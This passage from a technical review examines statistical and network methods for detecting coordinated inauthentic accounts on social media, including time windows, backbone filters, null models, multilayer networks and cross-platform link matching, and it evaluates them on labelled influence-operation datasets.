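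These results all concern reposts and a single community-detection algorithm, and the timing of links and copied text may differ. The results therefore justify running the analysis with several window lengths instead of a standard one, since two campaigns in the same collection could look entirely different with a ten-second window.

### Joining windows that are far apart

Most analysts match actions within time windows, then combine all the windows into one network. Weber and Falzon showed how this can create groups that never existed. Suppose accounts A and B share a link in January, and B and C share a different link in November. The combined network joins A to B and B to C, so all three are in one connected group, although A and C have nothing in common except B.

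They found a milder case among the Internet Research Agency's accounts. Three accounts in one group followed similar patterns of activity in September and October 2016, but then one diverged from the other two and stopped posting for several weeks. If the data had covered only the last two months of the year, the method might not have placed that account in the group.

The order of matching actions can also correct a misleading edge. Weber and Falzon describe "cheerleaders", accounts that repost whatever a chosen account has just reposted. The target may be unaware of them, but an undirected network links it to them as if it were taking part. If four cheerleaders take turns, each has an edge to the target but not to the others, so the group forms a star with the target at its centre.

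To look for real examples, Weber and Falzon took the Republican convention data, set the window to 10 seconds and kept only pairs of accounts with more than ten shared reposts. One group surrounded @TrumpWarRoom, an official campaign account. Over four days, three of its members reposted the same posts as @TrumpWarRoom within 10 seconds a total of 171 times, and always came second. If the order had been random, even the least active of the three, with 18 matches, would have had about one chance in 262,000 of always coming second. A follower who passes on a repost from their feed would also come second, but seldom within 10 seconds. All three also scored high on Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be automated, and Weber and Falzon thought the three were probably bots.

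A star shape alone is much weaker evidence. In data from an Australian election, another star grew steadily as Weber and Falzon lengthened the window from 15 minutes to a day. They thought it unlikely that all its members were cheerleaders. The central account may have reposted so much that others matched it by accident, and the longer window gave them more chances to do so.

### Following accounts from one window to the next

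As one remedy, Weber and Falzon suggested keeping a separate network for each window and connecting the copies of each account across them. Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues applied this idea in *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2023) to the British election data and to 263.5 million tweets from the month before the 2020 American election. As in the earlier British study, they kept the top 1% of accounts by reposts.

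One study used seven-day windows that moved forward one day at a time. For each window, it built a similarity network from shared reposts, with TF-IDF cosine weights, and removed the edges that chance could explain. It stacked these networks as layers and linked each account to itself in other layers. It then ran Leiden, a community-detection algorithm, on the whole stack, so an account could belong to different communities in different windows.

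The large communities stayed recognisable. Five of the seven British communities in the single network shared more than 60% of their members with one of the new communities, as did nine of the ten American ones. But the Labour community split into three, with similar themes but different histories. One of them almost doubled in size between 21 and 26 November. One of the ten largest American communities, made up of Hong Kong protesters who supported Trump, lost more than half its members in the last weeks before the vote.

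Some groups also replaced their members while staying about the same size, which a chart of group sizes would not reveal. Tardelli and colleagues therefore compared each community's weekly membership with that of its counterpart in the single network for the whole month. Only three communities, two British and one American, kept a Jaccard overlap above 0.6 throughout. Three more matched less well, and the rest stayed below 0.4. The single network therefore shows fairly well which camps existed, but it is a poor guide to who belonged to them in a given week.

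About half of the British accounts and 93% of the American ones belonged to more than one community during the month. Tardelli and colleagues define three types of user:

- Stationary users stay in one community throughout.
- Influenced users move to a new community and never leave it, having spent at least a third of the period there.
- Volatile users move at least three times and spend less than a third of the period in any one community.

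Calling these accounts "influenced" goes further than the data can support. Their hashtags and network positions did drift towards their new community, as they would if the users had been persuaded, but the same drift would appear if a user's own interests changed or the news moved on to another subject. Some moves may also come from the algorithm that assigns accounts to communities. Most took place between politically similar communities, and an account with ties to two such groups can end up in either after a small change in its reposts. Sartori, Tardelli and colleagues, in *Insights into using temporal coordinated behaviour to explore connections between social media*, have begun to address the question of influence by analysing the messages that users saw.

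To test whether the layers also help with detection, Tardelli and colleagues used a month of data from the Honduran influence operation and a comparable set of genuine accounts. A single network reached an F1 of 0.82. The layered version scored between 0.75 and 0.91 depending on the window and the step, so some settings made it worse than the single network. It did best with three-day windows that moved two days at a time. Like Loru and colleagues with their cut-offs, Tardelli and colleagues used the labels to find the best setting. They also discarded every community without an inauthentic account before computing the score, so groups made up entirely of genuine users did not lower it.

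## Separating coordination from chance: thresholds, backbones and null models

A time window removes some coincidences, but most edges in a similarity network still join unrelated accounts. In the example with 1,000 accounts, the viral post V alone creates 124,750 edges among its 500 reposters, about a quarter of all possible pairs. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021), in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model*, note that networks projected this way are typically dense, and that an edge's weight does not necessarily reflect the strength of the relationship.

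The same thing happens outside social media. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, linked 226 countries by the products they export, and 95% of pairs shared at least one product. Only 672 of the 24,238 links were stronger than chance could plausibly explain.

Analysts delete most of the network's edges before they look for groups of accounts. Mannocci and colleagues cite 40 works that use a threshold, seven that keep only each account's nearest neighbours and ten that apply a statistical test. The edges that pass a statistical test form the network's backbone.

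### Cutting at a weight or a percentile

With a fixed threshold, the analyst chooses a weight, deletes every lighter edge and drops the accounts left with no edges. A percentile threshold instead keeps a chosen percentage of the heaviest edges, so the cutoff weight depends on the data. Pacheco and colleagues kept the heaviest 0.5% or 1% of edges for three of their traces. *Israel-Hamas War on X* kept only the top 0.001%, which left 11 groups containing 541 of the 1.5 million accounts in the data.

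Nizzoli and colleagues object that such cut-offs are arbitrary. When they applied the 0.9 cut-off from the earlier work on reposts to their network of British superspreaders, only six edges remained. Cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.5 kept more accounts, but the Conservative cluster grew much more than the Labour cluster or the cluster around Backto60, a campaign for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age changed. The choice of cut-off therefore affected which political camp appeared most coordinated.

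A cut-off that suits one dataset may also be useless for another. Mannocci and colleagues point out that edge weights are distributed differently in every dataset and for every trace, so an analyst has to examine each case separately. People share hashtags far more often than individual posts, for example, so a cut-off that works for hashtags may delete nearly every edge in a repost network.

Percentile thresholds adapt to these differences but, like CooRTweet, keep some edges even when nobody is coordinating. When an operation dominates the data, they instead discard coordinated pairs. In the filtered Venezuelan campaign, 475 of the 579 accounts are labelled, so two-thirds of all possible pairs join two labelled accounts. Keeping 0.5% of all possible pairs would retain fewer than 1% of these labelled pairs.

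Pacheco and colleagues defend strict filtering because it puts precision before recall, and their main concern was to avoid mistaking spontaneous collective behaviour for coordination. This is a reasonable priority for anyone who plans to name accounts publicly or ask a platform to suspend them, since a false accusation does more harm than a missed account. Nizzoli and colleagues accept that the six edges above 0.9 undoubtedly reflected coordinated behaviour. But the defence holds only if heavy edges are unlikely to arise by chance, which isn't always true of busy accounts.

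### Keeping each account's nearest neighbours

In a nearest-neighbour graph, the analyst keeps an edge only if one of the two accounts is among the k accounts most similar to the other. This preserves small or quiet groups that a single cut-off for the whole network might delete, because each account's edges are ranked only against one another.

The right value of k depends on the network, as Mannocci and colleagues note. Large and small values both cause problems. With k set to 10, an independent account with ten neighbours keeps all ten edges, however weak. With the same k, each account in a group of 68 that all match one another perfectly picks ten of its 67 equally strong edges arbitrarily. The group may stay connected, but its density no longer shows how tightly its members were coordinated.

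### The disparity filter

Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, proposed a filter that compares an edge with the other edges of the same account. Its null hypothesis is that the account divides its total weight at random among its edges.

Suppose the account has k edges. To divide its weight at random, place k − 1 points at random on a line of length 1, cutting the line into k pieces. Each piece represents one edge's share of the weight. The first piece is at least as long as some length p only if all k − 1 points fall beyond p, and each point does so with probability 1 − p. The same holds for every other piece. If w is the edge's weight and s is the total weight of all the account's edges, the edge's actual share is w/s, and the chance of a share at least this large is

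score = (1 − w/s)^(k − 1)

A low score means the edge carries an unusually large share of an account's total edge weight. The analyst keeps an edge if its score is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, for at least one of the two accounts. If an account has only one edge, that edge carries all its weight, so the analyst keeps it only if its score is below the level for the other account.

| Account's edges | Share of weight on this edge | Score | Kept at 0.05? |
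|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.10 | No |
| 10 | 50% | 0.002 | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | 0.39 | No |
| 100 | 10% | 0.00003 | Yes |

An edge that carries a tenth of an account's total edge weight is average if the account has ten edges, but ten times the average if it has 100. With only two edges, even a very uneven split is quite likely to happen by chance.

Serrano and colleagues tested the disparity filter on passenger traffic between 1,078 American airports. At a significance level of 0.05, it kept 17% of the routes but 66% of the airports and 83% of the total weight. A single weight cut-off lost most of the airports when it kept a similar share of the routes or the total weight, because small airports have no heavy routes. *backbone* (2022), a paper on a software package for such filters, gives a toy example with hubs of very different sizes. The disparity filter preserved the hub-and-spoke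 pattern, but a cut-off at the average weight did not.

Nizzoli and colleagues used this filter on the British election data. It kept 276,775 edges, less than 0.5% of the possible pairs, whereas a cut-off of 0.9 kept only six. The filtered network covered a wide range of edge weights, so the researchers could study loosely coordinated groups as well as tight ones.

The filter can miss the groups an analyst most wants to find. If an account's edges all have the same weight, every score is at least 0.37, however many edges it has. For example, if the 68 TikTok accounts that all posted the same hashtag sequences had no links to anyone else, every edge would have the maximum weight of 1, but the filter would delete the whole group. If each account also had 1,000 edges of weight 0.01 to ordinary users, the scores within the group would be below 0.000001 and the filter would keep the group. An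 analyst who deletes weak edges before applying the disparity filter can therefore lose the most tightly coordinated accounts.

The filter also keeps some edges by chance. Even if every account divided its weight at random, 5% of an account's edges would pass at the 0.05 level. Since an edge needs to pass at only one end, nearly 10% of all edges could survive.

A more basic problem is that the filter works after projection, which discards information about the items. Neal and colleagues illustrate this with finches on the Galapagos Islands. A filter of this type compares the numbers of islands that pairs of species share, but ignores how many other species live on those islands and how many islands there are. On social media, the filter therefore can't correct for an item's popularity, except through any discount the analyst has already built into the weights, such as TF-IDF. It also doesn't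 correct for an account's activity, because s measures how much the account resembles others, not how much it posted.

### Testing whether an overlap is surprising

Null models for the account-item network use information that projection discards. The analyst calculates how much two accounts would overlap if they chose items independently, and keeps the edge between them only if the actual overlap is much larger. The usual measure is a p-value, the probability that chance would produce an overlap at least as large as the one observed.

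The simplest null model, described in *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019), assumes that each account picks items at random, with every item equally likely. Suppose one account reposted 50 of 1,000 posts and another reposted 40 of the same 1,000. Under this model they would have 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2 posts in common on average, and the hypergeometric distribution gives a probability of about 0.0005 that they would have eight or more.

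A p-value that small is convincing for one pair chosen in advance, but analysts test every pair. Among the 58 million pairs of British superspreaders, about 2.9 million would pass a test at the 0.05 level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.0000000009. A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false edges among those kept. *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems* (2010) compared the two corrections on 66 organisms linked by the gene families they share. The Bonferroni network had only 216 edges and left eight organisms with none. Controlling the false discovery rate kept all the organisms connected, and algorithms could find clear communities in that network but not in the raw one.

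Very active accounts can pass even a corrected test too easily. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X, looked for outside accounts that amplified the coordinated ones. On average, 1.83% of outsiders' reposts were of the coordinated accounts, so an outsider with 10,000 reposts would be expected to repost them 183 times. If it reposted them 230 times, the probability of a count at least that high arising by chance would be less than one in a thousand, but those reposts would still be only 2.3% of its total. The study therefore also required at least half of an account's reposts, replies or quotes to be directed at the coordinated accounts. The same problem affects pairs of very active accounts, because a tiny excess of shared items becomes statistically significant when there are enough items.

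### Allowing for popular items

The urn calculation assumes that all items are equally likely to be chosen, which is false on social media. Catalano and Mantegna derive an approximate correction for networks in which each account uses only a small share of the items. It multiplies the expected overlap by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the variance of the items' popularity divided by the square of its mean.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 posts had 100 reposters each and the other 900 had ten each. The mean is 19 reposters and the variance is 729, so ρ is 729/361 = 2.02. The two accounts would then share about six posts by chance instead of two, and an overlap of eight or more would happen about a quarter of the time instead of once in 2,000.

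One of the two main ways to account for popularity more exactly is to shuffle the account-item network many times, keeping each account's number of items and each item's number of users the same. Neal and colleagues call this the fixed degree sequence model. It is slow because each p-value comes from counting shuffled networks. Detecting a p-value as small as 0.0000000009 would take more than a billion shuffles.

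The other way is to match each account's activity and each item's popularity only on average. The bipartite configuration model does this by giving every account a probability of using each item, set so that the expected totals equal the observed ones. A formula then gives the p-value of an overlap without any shuffling. Because an account's activity varies from one random network to another, overlaps vary more than they do under exact matching, so a given overlap is less unusual.

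Neal and colleagues show the difference with a network of cities linked by the firms that have offices in them. Milan and Paris shared 26 firms. The p-value for this overlap was 0.0033 under exact shuffling and 0.0275 under the average-based model. They used a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, which requires a p-value below 0.025, so the two cities were linked only under exact shuffling. Across the whole network, the two backbones had a Jaccard similarity of 0.36. Raising the average-based model's significance level to 0.12 increased this to 0.81.

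Catalano and Mantegna compared these methods on three networks, using exact shuffling as the reference and the Bonferroni correction throughout.

| Network | Variation in item popularity (ρ) | Links kept by exact shuffling | By the urn test | By the average-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms sharing gene families | 0.87 | 882 | 2,067 | 604 |
| Countries sharing exports | 0.26 | 672 | 1,532 | 291 |
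| Ingredients sharing recipes | 0.02 | 373 | 293 | 228 |

In the first two networks, the urn test kept every link that exact shuffling kept, plus 1,185 and 860 others. This problem did not arise in the ingredient network, because all the recipes had similar numbers of ingredients. The average-based model added no false links in any of the networks but missed 31% to 57% of the links that exact shuffling kept. Catalano and Mantegna stress that exact shuffling, the reference here, is itself a hypothesis about randomness and not the truth. Still, popularity probably varies far more on social media than among gene families, so an analyst who ignores this variation should expect many false links.

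Researchers have used the average-based model on Twitter mainly to study political audiences. *Extracting significant signal of news consumption from social networks* (2019) linked verified users in the Italian election debate by the number of unverified users who had reposted both, and kept only the statistically significant links. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* (2023) found that politicians of similar orientation clustered together in a network filtered this way, and that a community-detection algorithm separated the groups more cleanly than in the unfiltered network. These results support the filter, but they also show that significant overlap often reflects shared politics, and politicians' audiences can overlap more than chance would predict even if the politicians aren't working together.

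### Shuffling a list of posts, hashtags or links

Pacheco and colleagues suggested shuffling the account-item network to obtain p-values for coordination, but left this to future work. In October 2026, Silva and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, published a study with such a method. They compute TF-IDF cosine similarities separately for reposts, hashtags and links, and calculate how unusual each similarity is given how active the two accounts are.

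The method starts with a two-column list that has one row for each time an account used an item. Suppose account A used #vote twice and #debate once, B used #vote once and C used #rally once, so the list has five rows. If the analyst keeps the account column in place and shuffles the item column, A still has three uses and #vote still appears three times, but the pairing of accounts with hashtags is random.

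Repeating the full shuffle and recomputing every weight would take too long, so Silva and colleagues approximate it:

1. They count each account's uses of a trace. This number is the account's activity.
2. For each combination of two activity levels, they create pairs of imaginary accounts by drawing items at random from the list. Popular items occupy more rows, so they come up more often.
3. They compute the similarity of each imaginary pair, using IDF values averaged over 1,000 full shuffles.
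4. They do this 100,000 times per combination, which shows how similar two such accounts tend to be by chance.

If B is the number of draws and β is the number that were at least as similar as the real pair, the p-value is

p = (1 + β)/(1 + B)

With 499 such draws out of 100,000, p is 500/100,001, or about 0.005. Adding 1 to both numbers makes the lowest possible p-value about 0.00001 instead of zero. Two accounts that share no items get a p-value of 1.

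Drawing from the list reproduces each item's popularity only on average, whereas the real list has a fixed number of rows for each item. It also lets a simulated account repost the same popular post several times, which real accounts seldom do. These approximations are probably harmless for hashtags but may somewhat distort the results for reposts.

### Why similarity alone misleads

In the data on the Cuban operation, the method distinguished two pairs of accounts that both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, the p-value was below 0.01, so chance would rarely produce such a close match. For the more active pair, it was above 0.9, so more than 90% of random pairs with the same activity were at least as similar.

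Active accounts resemble one another even without coordination. Two accounts that each draw ten hashtags at random will probably get different ones. After 500 draws, both will have used the popular hashtags in roughly the same proportions as everyone else, so their vectors will point in almost the same direction. In the Cuban data, the median similarity of random pairs with equal activity rose from about 0.2 at ten uses to above 0.9 at 500.

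This weakens the case for using strict cut-offs to protect innocent accounts. A hashtag cut-off of 0.9 would flag most pairs of independent accounts with 500 uses each but miss a coordinated pair with ten uses and a similarity of 0.7. The result comes from hashtags in one campaign, and chance similarity should be lower for reposts because there are far more posts than hashtags to choose from, but the bias would be in the same direction.

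Silva and colleagues also examined about 800,000 linked pairs and found that fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01, when chance alone would produce about 1%. A plausible reason is that people have particular interests, so most pairs of real accounts overlap less than pairs whose items are drawn from the whole discussion. A p-value below 0.01 is therefore weak evidence about any single pair. The smallest possible p-value, 0.00001, is also too high for a Bonferroni correction. The 1,933 accounts in the filtered Cuban data form almost 1.9 million pairs, so the corrected level would be about 0.00000003 and no edge could pass.

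### Multiplying the evidence

Each pair of accounts now has up to three p-values, one per trace. Silva and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. One keeps only the smallest, so that a pair is judged by its most suspicious behaviour, and the other multiplies them. If a pair has p-values of 0.04 for reposts, 0.05 for hashtags and 0.5 for links, the smallest is 0.04 and the product is 0.001. Multiplication can therefore reveal a pair that is moderately unusual in several ways but not extreme in any.

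They then gave each account a score based on its partners, meaning all the accounts with which it shared at least one item. They used four rules:

- take the value for the most suspicious partner;
- multiply the values for all partners;
- count the partners whose value is below a cut-off, such as 0.05;
- apply eigenvector centrality, which gives an account a high score if it is linked to other high-scoring accounts, to the network of edges below the cut-off.

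With two ways of combining traces and four ways of combining partners, there were eight variants in all.

These products are not calibrated p-values, so a score of 0.01 does not correspond to a 1% chance of a false alarm. Multiplying p-values below 1 makes the result smaller even when each one is unremarkable. Three p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.125, but if the traces were independent, chance would produce a product that low about 66% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because people who repost the same politicians also tend to use the same hashtags. An account's partners are not independent of each other either.

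Multiplying across partners creates a larger distortion, because an account can rank as more suspicious simply by sharing items with many others. An account with five highly suspicious partners, each with a value of 0.01, gets a score of 10⁻¹⁰. An account with 34 ordinary partners, each with a value of 0.5, gets a lower score and so ranks as more suspicious. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are uncalibrated and use them only to rank accounts, but this bias can change the ranking.

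### Results on nine campaigns

The method performed best on average when it multiplied across both traces and partners, with a mean AUC of about 0.75 across the nine labelled campaigns and the highest average precision among the top hundred accounts. The table shows the AUC for three of the eight variants, and those three all multiply across traces.

| Campaign | Most suspicious partner | All partners multiplied | Number of suspicious partners |
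|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cuba | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Ecuador | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| UAE | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Iran 3 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| China 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Iran 4 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Iran 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Iran 6 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Counting suspicious partners worked almost as well as multiplying across all of them, and it is easier to interpret. Lowering the cut-off for counting from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.001 gave similar results. Eigenvector centrality was less consistent, with the best AUC of any variant for Iran 4 (0.79) and the worst for Iran 6 (0.22).

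An AUC of 0.34 is worse than random ordering and means that controls usually ranked above labelled accounts. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.66, but an analyst without labels could not know to reverse it. Six of the eight variants had an AUC below 0.5 for this campaign.

In that dataset, the control accounts had more surprising overlaps with one another than the operation's accounts did. The controls may have included spammers or tight groups of like-minded users. Group size may also have contributed, because members of a larger group have more potential partners. After filtering, Iran 6 had 700 controls and only 148 labelled accounts, while labelled accounts outnumbered controls in the Venezuela 1, UAE and Iran 3 data. But group size cannot be the whole explanation, since the method reached 0.97 on the Cuban data, where controls outnumbered labelled accounts by more than three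 to one.

Silva and colleagues showed that a null model changes which pairs are suspicious, but they did not compare their method with a plain similarity threshold or any other existing detector, so it remains unclear whether the correction improves detection. The scores also cover only accounts that passed the activity thresholds, which removed about half of the labelled accounts.

The method also ignores timing, like any similarity score computed without a time window. The researchers note that shared topics and communities can also produce a low p-value without coordination. In their null model, accounts draw from the entire discussion, so supporters of the same party will overlap more than the model predicts even if they plan nothing together. Shuffling items only among accounts interested in the same party or topic would build this ordinary overlap into the null model. But an operation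 that supplied most of the accounts in that group would then look normal, much as it lowers the IDF of its own posts.

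## Combining several kinds of behaviour and several platforms

Every method so far compares accounts on one trace at a time, except that of Silva and colleagues, which combines three. But operators often divide the work among accounts. Suppose that accounts A, B and C repost the same politician, while C, D and E share links to the same fake news site. A repost network would connect only the first three accounts, and a link network only the last three. To find the whole team, an analyst would have to notice that C is in both groups.

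An operation may also not show up in the type of behaviour that the analyst chose to compare. The TikTok accounts that promoted a film used no hashtags, and in the benchmark by Iannucci and colleagues, counting shared reposts failed to detect the Iranian campaigns.

The usual remedy is a multiplex network, which has one layer for each trace. All the layers draw on the same set of accounts, but an edge means similar reposting in the repost layer and similar link sharing in the link layer. An account can have a copy in each layer, and these copies are connected.

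### Rules for merging the layers

Suppose an analyst compares accounts by reposts, hashtags and links, builds a network layer for each, and normally deletes edges with a weight below 0.5. Accounts P and Q have a similarity of 0.3 in all three layers. Accounts R and S have a similarity of 0.8 for reposts and zero for the other two. Whether each pair stays connected depends on how the analyst merges the layers and whether they apply the cut-off before or after merging.

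| Rule | P and Q (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | R and S (0.8, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Any-layer union, after the cut-off | No edge | Edge |
| Sum of weights, before the cut-off | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sum of weights, after the cut-off | No edge | 0.8 |
| All-layer intersection, before the cut-off | Edge | No edge |
| All-layer intersection, after the cut-off | No edge | No edge |
| Majority vote among separately found groups | Together if two layers group them | Apart, unless a second layer groups them through other accounts |
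| Clustering that keeps the layers apart | May be together in all three layers | May be together in the repost layer only |

An **any-layer union** links two accounts if at least one layer links them. Luceri and colleagues merged five Twitter traces this way, and *Israel-Hamas War on X* followed their approach. The union finds groups that use only one trace, but it also includes every layer's false links. If each of five layers wrongly links 1% of innocent pairs, and the errors are independent, the union wrongly links 4.9% of them.

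Some of the five layers may contribute nothing. In the Israel-Hamas data, only reposts and vocabulary produced groups. The activity filters had let through 159,120 accounts for reposts but only 227 for links.

In a weighted sum, several weak similarities can add up to a strong one, much as they do when Silva and colleagues multiply p-values. But weights in different layers are on different scales. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* reports that in the British election data, the average weight after filtering was 0.92 for links and 0.17 for mentions, so in a simple sum an average link edge counts for more than five average mention edges. An analyst can replace each weight with its rank within its layer, or give each layer a multiplier, but has to choose the multipliers without knowing which layer matters most.

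Iannucci and colleagues also object that merging makes coordination easier to hide. An operator could have the accounts perform many irrelevant actions, such as liking random posts, while coordinating them through hashtags. In the merged network, the accounts' edges to unrelated accounts would dilute their edges to one another.

All-layer intersection links two accounts only if every layer links them. This gives strong evidence about the few pairs that qualify, but it misses any operation that divides the work among its accounts.

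In the **consensus** approach, the analyst finds groups in each layer separately and then reconciles them, for example by a vote. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* describes Emeric and Victor's method, which runs Louvain on each layer and then a voting algorithm. This approach combines group memberships instead of weights, so the layers' weights can be on different scales. However, a group that exists in only one layer can lose the vote, and the vote can't group accounts P and Q if their ties are too weak for any single layer to group them.

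Some clustering algorithms keep each behaviour or platform as a separate network layer and work on all the layers at once. Generalised Louvain looks for groups whose members have stronger ties within each layer than their overall level of connection would predict, and adds a bonus whenever an account's copies in two layers fall into the same group. Ties between two accounts can therefore count in every layer where they occur, and an account that appears in two layers can join a group of reposters and a group of link sharers into one. With no bonus, the layers are clustered independently. With a very large bonus, each account has to stay in the same group across all layers. The analyst has to set the bonus, and no value is obviously right.

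### Do extra traces add anything?

*Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, whose lead author also led the survey of 122 papers, tested most of these rules on two Twitter datasets: the British election collection and the largest Russian campaign in the collection by Seckin and colleagues. The Russian dataset contains 3,293 labelled accounts and 31,303 controls, with posts from 2009 to 2018.

The researchers built separate layers for reposts, replies, mentions, hashtags and links, and weighted the edges by TF-IDF cosine similarity. For Britain, they kept the 5% of accounts most active in each type of action and ignored the hashtags and party accounts used to collect the data. They used overlapping windows of six hours for Britain and seven days for Russia. Then they removed pairs of accounts with few shared actions and, in each layer, edges below the median weight.

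The table compares the groups of more than 200 accounts that Louvain found in the British repost layer with those it found in each of the other layers.

| Other layer | Groups in both | Only in the repost layer | Only in the other layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hashtags | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Links | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Replies | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The repost and mention layers match less closely than they seem to, although mentions appear to add nothing to reposts. Two groups counted as the same if their overlap score was at least 0.5, and the layers scored only 0.38 on normalised mutual information, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical groupings. About 71% of the edges in the repost layer also appeared in the mention layer. Some of the similarity between the layers may be automatic, because Twitter's data have traditionally presented a repost as text beginning with the original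 author's handle.

Comparing shared links found the most groups that reposts had missed, and none of the groups found through replies matched a group found through reposts. Links and replies are therefore both worth including, but these results don't show that the new groups were coordinated. The British data have no labels, and people who reply to the same politicians during an election may simply be arguing with them.

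Merging the layers by union gave a British network of 39,646 accounts and 7.3 million edges. Linked pairs had ties in an average of 1.36 of the five layers, and at least half had a tie in just one. Requiring ties in all five left 257 accounts and 375 edges. In the Russian data, the same rule left six accounts, in three pairs, from a campaign of more than 3,000. Intersecting this many layers can give an analyst a few accounts to start from, but it doesn't show what an operation as a whole looks like.

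The researchers tried the union without weights, with the number of layers as the weight, and with summed weights, and the groups hardly differed. Merging the layers made more difference than the choice of weights. With Louvain, the union lost more of the groups found in single layers than clustering that kept the layers separate. The separate-layer clustering lost only two groups in the British data and one in the Russian data, although the two British groups had high average weights.

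The British result reversed with Infomap, another community-detection algorithm. The union lost one group, while the multilayer version of Infomap put nearly all accounts into a few huge clusters. Keeping the layers separate therefore does not help if the algorithm then groups nearly all accounts together.

The Russian labels allow a more direct check. With multilayer Louvain, the three largest groups had 1,020, 922 and 905 members, and each consisted almost entirely of labelled accounts or almost entirely of controls. These sizes appear to count an account once for each layer it appears in, since the three largest Infomap groups have more members in total than the network has accounts. Single layers and unions produced similarly pure groups, so purity is no reason to combine traces. The researchers' better evidence is that multilayer Louvain detected 40 coordinated groups, substantially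 more than the union did.

The 40 groups can't be counted as 40 successes, though. The labels don't record how the operation was organised, so some of the groups may be fragments of one team. The group of 922 accounts, the second-largest in the network, contained only controls, and an analyst without labels could not have told from its size that the accounts were innocent.

### Giving each trace its own time scale

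Accounts may repost a message within seconds but take hours to share a link, so a single time window is unlikely to suit every layer. Iannucci and colleagues let the value of a match fade with the delay, at a different rate for each trace. For every item that two accounts both used, they take each action by one account and measure the gap to the next matching action by the other, in both directions. The edge weight is the sum, over all items and gaps, of

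e^(−β × gap) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of accounts that used the item and β sets how fast the value fades. Dividing by n − 1 is Newman's discount for popular items.

Suppose J posts a hashtag at 5:55, 6:00 and 6:15, K posts it at 6:02, and five accounts use it in total. K's post comes 7 and 2 minutes after J's first two posts and 13 minutes before the third. With β = 0, time has no effect and the weight is 3/4 = 0.75. With β = 0.1 per minute, the weight is (0.50 + 0.82 + 0.27)/4 = 0.40, and with β = 1 it is 0.03.

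The program can ignore time gaps that are long enough to add almost nothing to the weight. With β = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.001, these are gaps above 69 minutes. Repetition still raises the weight, so very active accounts keep some of the advantage they have in plain counts.

Iannucci and colleagues choose β without labels by trying values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01 for each layer. They run the Leiden algorithm on each resulting network and keep the value that gives the highest modularity, a score for how cleanly a network divides into groups. However, a network can divide cleanly into groups that are not coordinated. A high β also leaves few edges with appreciable weight, and they warn that modularity can produce spurious groups in sparse networks.

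They then run a multilayer version of Leiden on four layers: reposts, hashtags, mentions and links. A simulation covered six planted accounts and 40 ordinary ones over a week, and in one version the planted accounts took turns being active. Using a single layer split the planted accounts into two groups, for an F1 of 0.67, and adding a second layer reunited them. However, the ordinary accounts acted at uniformly random times, which makes them much easier to distinguish from the planted ones than real users following the same news would be.

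On the 26 labelled campaigns, the four-layer method came first of 20 on weighted precision, with an average rank of 3.12. Each layer did worse alone, with average ranks of 5.85 for reposts, 8.00 for mentions, 8.81 for hashtags and 9.54 for links. Over all six measures in the benchmark, the four-layer method came second with an average rank of 5.10, behind the older method that counts shared mentions within five minutes, which had 4.74.

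The definition of weighted precision matters here:

weighted precision = Σ(size × p²) / Σ(size × p)

where p is the share of a group's members that are labelled, and groups of one count as zero. Take a group of 100 accounts that is 90% labelled and one of 50 that is 10% labelled. The score is (81 + 0.5)/(90 + 5) = 0.86. Adding a third group of 1,000 innocent accounts changes nothing, because its p is zero. Iannucci and colleagues chose this deliberately, to avoid penalising a method for sorting genuine users into groups. But an analyst would have to investigate that third group, and the score does not reflect the work.

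The four-layer method also tends to break operations into small pieces. In the UAE campaign, the group that best matched the labels contained only labelled accounts, but it included only about 100 of the 3,658 (3%). The repost layer alone produced a group that also contained only labelled accounts and included 15% of them. Iannucci and colleagues suggest that a group found in one layer can split when the algorithm also considers the others. The method can therefore give analysts a reliable first set of accounts, but it is poor at showing how large an operation is.

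### What can be matched between platforms

An operation can also divide its work between platforms. This leaves far fewer traces to compare, because many identifiers work on only one site. For example, a repost on X refers to a post that has no counterpart on Telegram, and Facebook doesn't use TikTok's music identifiers. Web addresses can be compared across platforms if the analyst expands shortened links and removes the tracking codes that sites add. Pictures and sound can in principle be compared through fingerprints, although each platform may crop or compress them differently.

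Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, used links to compare accounts across X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 American election. They compared text only within each platform, because length limits and writing styles differ too much between them. That is a good reason not to compare whole messages by average similarity across platforms, but the restriction seems too strict for copied passages, since twenty identical words in a row are recognisable on any platform.

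The data covered May and June 2024 and came from searches for election keywords:

| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Posts | Different links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 6,137 | 46,310 | 15,009 |
| X | 178,379 | 6,021,428 | 582,052 |
| Telegram | 15,537 | 4,309,880 | 2,087,078 |

The researchers kept only accounts that shared at least 10 different links, and dropped links that occurred fewer than five times or were above the 90th percentile in frequency. They computed TF-IDF cosine similarities between accounts on the same platform and, separately, between accounts on different platforms.

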